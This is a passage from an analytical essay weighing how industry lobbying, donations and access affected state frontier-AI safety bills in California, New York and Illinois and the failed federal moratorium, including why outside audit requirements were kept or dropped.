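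Defending existing policy predicted success much better than money did. Having mid-level allies in government, such as committee chairs, also helped. Money mattered less partly because rich and poor groups often worked on the same side, and partly because a strong push by one side led the other to mobilize. Businesses had a slight advantage, but it was too small to explain much.

Money can still be useful despite these results. A reviewer for the Cato Institute notes that it secures a place in Washington politics, while issues that matter to the poor may never reach the agenda. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) tries to reconcile the book with research by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that interest groups do influence policy. It suggests that the positions of a few entrenched groups matter more than the total each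 side spends.

The best evidence on access comes from an experiment that the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran with a liberal group in the summer of 2013. The group was asking 191 members of the House, all from one party, to back a bill banning a chemical. It asked each office for a meeting with about a dozen local campaign donors. It told a randomly chosen third of the offices that the visitors were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents.

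Mic's *A New Experiment Reveals Who Your Congressman Is Really Working For* reports that 12.5% of the offices that knew about the donations (about eight of 64) offered a meeting with the member or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% of the others (about three of 127). The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size is uncertain because there were so few of these meetings. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman argue that big donors must get access even more easily. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They measured only who got a meeting, so their results don't show whether donations changed any votes.

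In 2018 the same two researchers analysed 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact has, on average, about zero effect on how people vote in general elections. They found that it was more persuasive in primaries, so a super PAC's threat is more believable in a primary than in a general election.

The vote studies apply less well to frontier-AI bills because they cover capped gifts to candidates, mostly before super PACs existed, and final votes on those bills have rarely been close. The access experiment is more relevant because few voters follow a technical bill, so a private conversation can count for more. *Lobbying and Policy Change* is also useful because its sample included many obscure issues, but it covered only the federal government, and a governor who can veto a bill alone may be easier to influence than 535 members of Congress.

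### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

The case that industry influenced the veto rests mainly on access. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* reports that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to help Newsom survive the 2021 recall vote. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, though that lobbying also covered dozens of other policies. Astral Codex Ten also names the investors Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan among the bill's influential opponents. Newsom said that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was".

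But Newsom had favoured the technology industry long before SB 1047. Google's founders attended his wedding in 2008, and the head of Salesforce is godfather to his eldest child. In 2013 he published a book urging governments to adopt technology faster. He twice vetoed bills requiring a human operator in heavy driverless vehicles, despite pressure from the Teamsters union. Yet in the same session as SB 1047 he signed a law limiting "addictive feeds" for children, which the industry groups Chamber of Progress and NetChoice had opposed.

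Newsom's own views explain this record better than the donations do. He regulated technology to protect children but resisted rules he thought would slow its development. Opposition from Google, Meta and OpenAI probably mattered, since he is unlikely to have vetoed SB 1047 if all three had asked him to sign it. It is much less certain that their spending mattered, because he might have vetoed the bill anyway after hearing the same objections from people he had known for decades.

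### Why SB 53 and the RAISE Act lost provisions

The evidence of influence is much better for SB 53, because a legislative committee wrote that lawmakers had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The main rival explanation is that Scott Wiener was following the expert report Newsom commissioned, and Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* confirms that the bill drew directly on that report.

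The experts' report hardly discussed liability, which could explain why SB 53 did not make developers liable for catastrophes. But the experts had recommended outside assessment, so their report can't explain why legislators removed outside audits. Wiener also needed a bill that Newsom would sign. That explanation still depends partly on industry influence, because Newsom's objections overlapped with the companies'.

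Industry lobbying very probably weakened SB 53's text, though nobody can say which cuts legislators would have made anyway. The money is harder to separate from the influence here than in the veto, because companies and trade associations pay lobbyists to read drafts and propose changes. Without those lobbyists, legislators would have received fewer detailed requests.

In New York, Governor Hochul had her own reason to copy California's law, since she wanted the two states' laws to match. President Trump's order against state AI laws may also have made a shared approach look safer. But the goal of consistency explains only some of the cuts, and it does not explain the lower fines. Public opinion does not explain the cuts either. San Francisco Public Press cites polling in which 84% of New Yorkers supported the Act.

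Industry pressure therefore explains the changes better than a desire for consistency alone, though the evidence is weaker than in California, where a committee put the reason in writing. The bill's supporters also raised money for Hochul, so donations alone don't explain her decision. The industry's advertisements cost little, and because she talked with the bill's sponsors in private, there is little public evidence of what changed her mind.

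### Why the moratorium failed

The companies and investors who wanted the 2025 moratorium lost, even though they had money, the support of the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee and a bill that Republicans badly wanted to pass. They were in a weak position because they wanted to change existing policy, as *Lobbying and Policy Change* would predict.

Spending by safety-aligned donors doesn't explain the ban's defeat well, because the ban was so broad that it united many opponents who had other reasons to resist it.

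The industry's spending failed to win the Senate, but it may have helped earlier to put the moratorium into the House bill. The main evidence that a16z drove that effort comes from two anonymous opponents of the moratorium. Ted Cruz and Jay Obernolte also believed in a national approach and may not have needed persuading.

### Illinois keeps the audits

Illinois is the most useful comparison, because its legislators faced much the same opponents over an audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 72 hours and hire an independent auditor every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and the audits begin a year later.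 Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits.

NetChoice, TechNet, CCIA, the Chamber of Progress and the American Innovators Network, which a16z backs, all opposed the bill or its audits. NetChoice (2026) asked legislators to at least remove the audits and warned that development would move to other states. Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, said the audits would burden start-ups with few or no lawyers. He also complained that Illinois was breaking a plan for "three states all following the same framework" (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*).

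The argument about start-ups was weak because the audits apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, though Kudon replied that revenue that high would soon be less exceptional. Opponents had a better point about the lack of auditing standards. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Legislators then added rules on who could do the audits, what they had to cover and how to protect company secrets.

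OpenAI and Anthropic supported the version of SB 315 that included the audits. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). NetChoice asked Governor JB Pritzker to veto it, but he signed it on 6 July.

| Bill | What happened to outside audits | Position of leading developers |
|---|---|---|
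| SB 53, California | One committee added them in July 2025 and another removed them in August | Anthropic endorsed the bill ten days after their removal |
| RAISE Act, New York | Legislators removed them before the vote in June 2025 | None is known to have supported them |
| SB 315, Illinois | They stayed in the law | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill |

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that New York passed an audit requirement and then removed it in negotiations. But MultiState reports that legislators removed it before the vote, so it was not among Hochul's cuts. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* attributes the removal to industry opposition.

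The split among the companies probably best explains the different result in Illinois. When trade associations called the audits unworkable, legislators could answer that two of the companies that would be audited disagreed. This fits the Sunlight Foundation's suggestion that who takes a position can matter more than how many groups do.

Other things had changed too. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, and the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, cited the model's hacking abilities when arguing for the law. Legislators could also copy most of the text from laws that two other states had already passed. Pritzker, a billionaire who has largely paid for his own campaigns, needed donors less than Newsom or Hochul did. It is impossible to tell from one state how much each of these mattered.

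OpenAI's support was recent. In April it had backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, under which a frontier developer that met basic transparency rules would not be liable for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people. The bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI". Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". After widespread criticism, OpenAI told senators in May that it did not support the liability shield and had testified for the bill because of its other provisions.

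The safety groups got their bill passed but accepted a modest audit, which checks whether a developer follows its own framework but not whether the framework is any good. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could pass the audit and still release something risky (*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Legislators also moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028 and stated that the law created no civil liability. Anthropic, the Secure AI Project, a state agency and Senate Republicans had all asked for amendments, but Schweikert does not say who asked for which changes.

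### More influence over the text, often in private

All four state bills passed their legislatures, in California and Illinois by margins of at least three to one. Yet all four were weakened, the RAISE Act after it passed and the others before. Industry opponents did much better in committee and with governors than in floor votes.

A politician gives up little by conceding a definition, because voters can see whether a bill became law but few will notice how it defines an incident. Hochul could still say she had signed an AI safety law after New York narrowed its incident rule. San Francisco Public Press found that this change took only 12 lines of California's text in a 455-line amendment.

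Weakening a bill can be what gets it passed, so the industry's influence over a bill's text can also affect whether it becomes law. Hochul might have vetoed the original RAISE Act, and a stronger SB 53 might have been vetoed, as SB 1047 was.

Several important cuts came from private bargaining, including the Appropriations Committee's decisions on SB 53 and Hochul's talks with the sponsors. In other fights, publicity seems to have hurt the industry. The moratorium passed the House inside a huge budget bill but failed as opposition grew, and OpenAI disowned the Illinois liability shield within about a month of the criticism.

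The evidence suggests that industry tends to do better out of public view, but five fights are too few to measure this tendency. One counterexample is Anthropic, which asked for amendments to SB 1047 in a public letter and got many of them. Secrecy also makes it easy to suspect that lobbying worked but hard to check, because outsiders can't see the private requests that failed.

### Looking for frightened legislators

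If Leading the Future's attack on Alex Bores worked as a warning, some legislators should have dropped or softened bills because of it. The closest example is the RAISE Act, but Hochul's power to veto the bill explains why its sponsors eventually compromised better than fear of a super PAC does. Hochul proposed her rewrite three weeks after the network named Bores as its target, and his co-sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, said that investors had put pressure on them. However, the sponsors refused her first offer while the attack was under way, and Gounardes introduced a stronger bill the following May.

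Illinois offers weak evidence against a general chilling effect. The state House voted unanimously for SB 315 five months after the first advertisement against Bores, although Leading the Future had put about $2.5 million into two Illinois congressional races in the same election cycle. The evidence is weak because OpenAI supported the bill and the unanimous vote left the network no individual legislator to single out. Transformer reports that the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, endorsed the bill after it passed. A bill that every large developer opposed would be a much better test of whether the spending deters legislators.

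Public accounts are also biased toward legislators who resisted. Gounardes and Doug Fiefia of Utah spoke openly about resisting pressure, and it made them look brave. A legislator who shelved a bill under pressure has little reason to say so publicly. No legislator is known to have admitted dropping a frontier-AI bill because of a super PAC.

Some supporters of regulation think the campaign backfired. According to Astral Codex Ten, they warned after the veto of SB 1047 that the industry would face a much harsher bill next time, but California passed a milder one in 2025. Transformer made a better version of the argument after the Illinois vote, writing that blocking federal rules had given states time to pass stronger laws, which Congress would then have to match. Wisor agreed that safety advocates have "a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books".

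The sponsors' statements support part of this. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois Senate, said, "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act." She was responding to the lack of a federal law, not to the attacks on Bores. None of the Illinois sponsors is known to have taken up the issue because of the super PACs, and they might have acted even if nobody had spent money to prevent federal regulation of AI.
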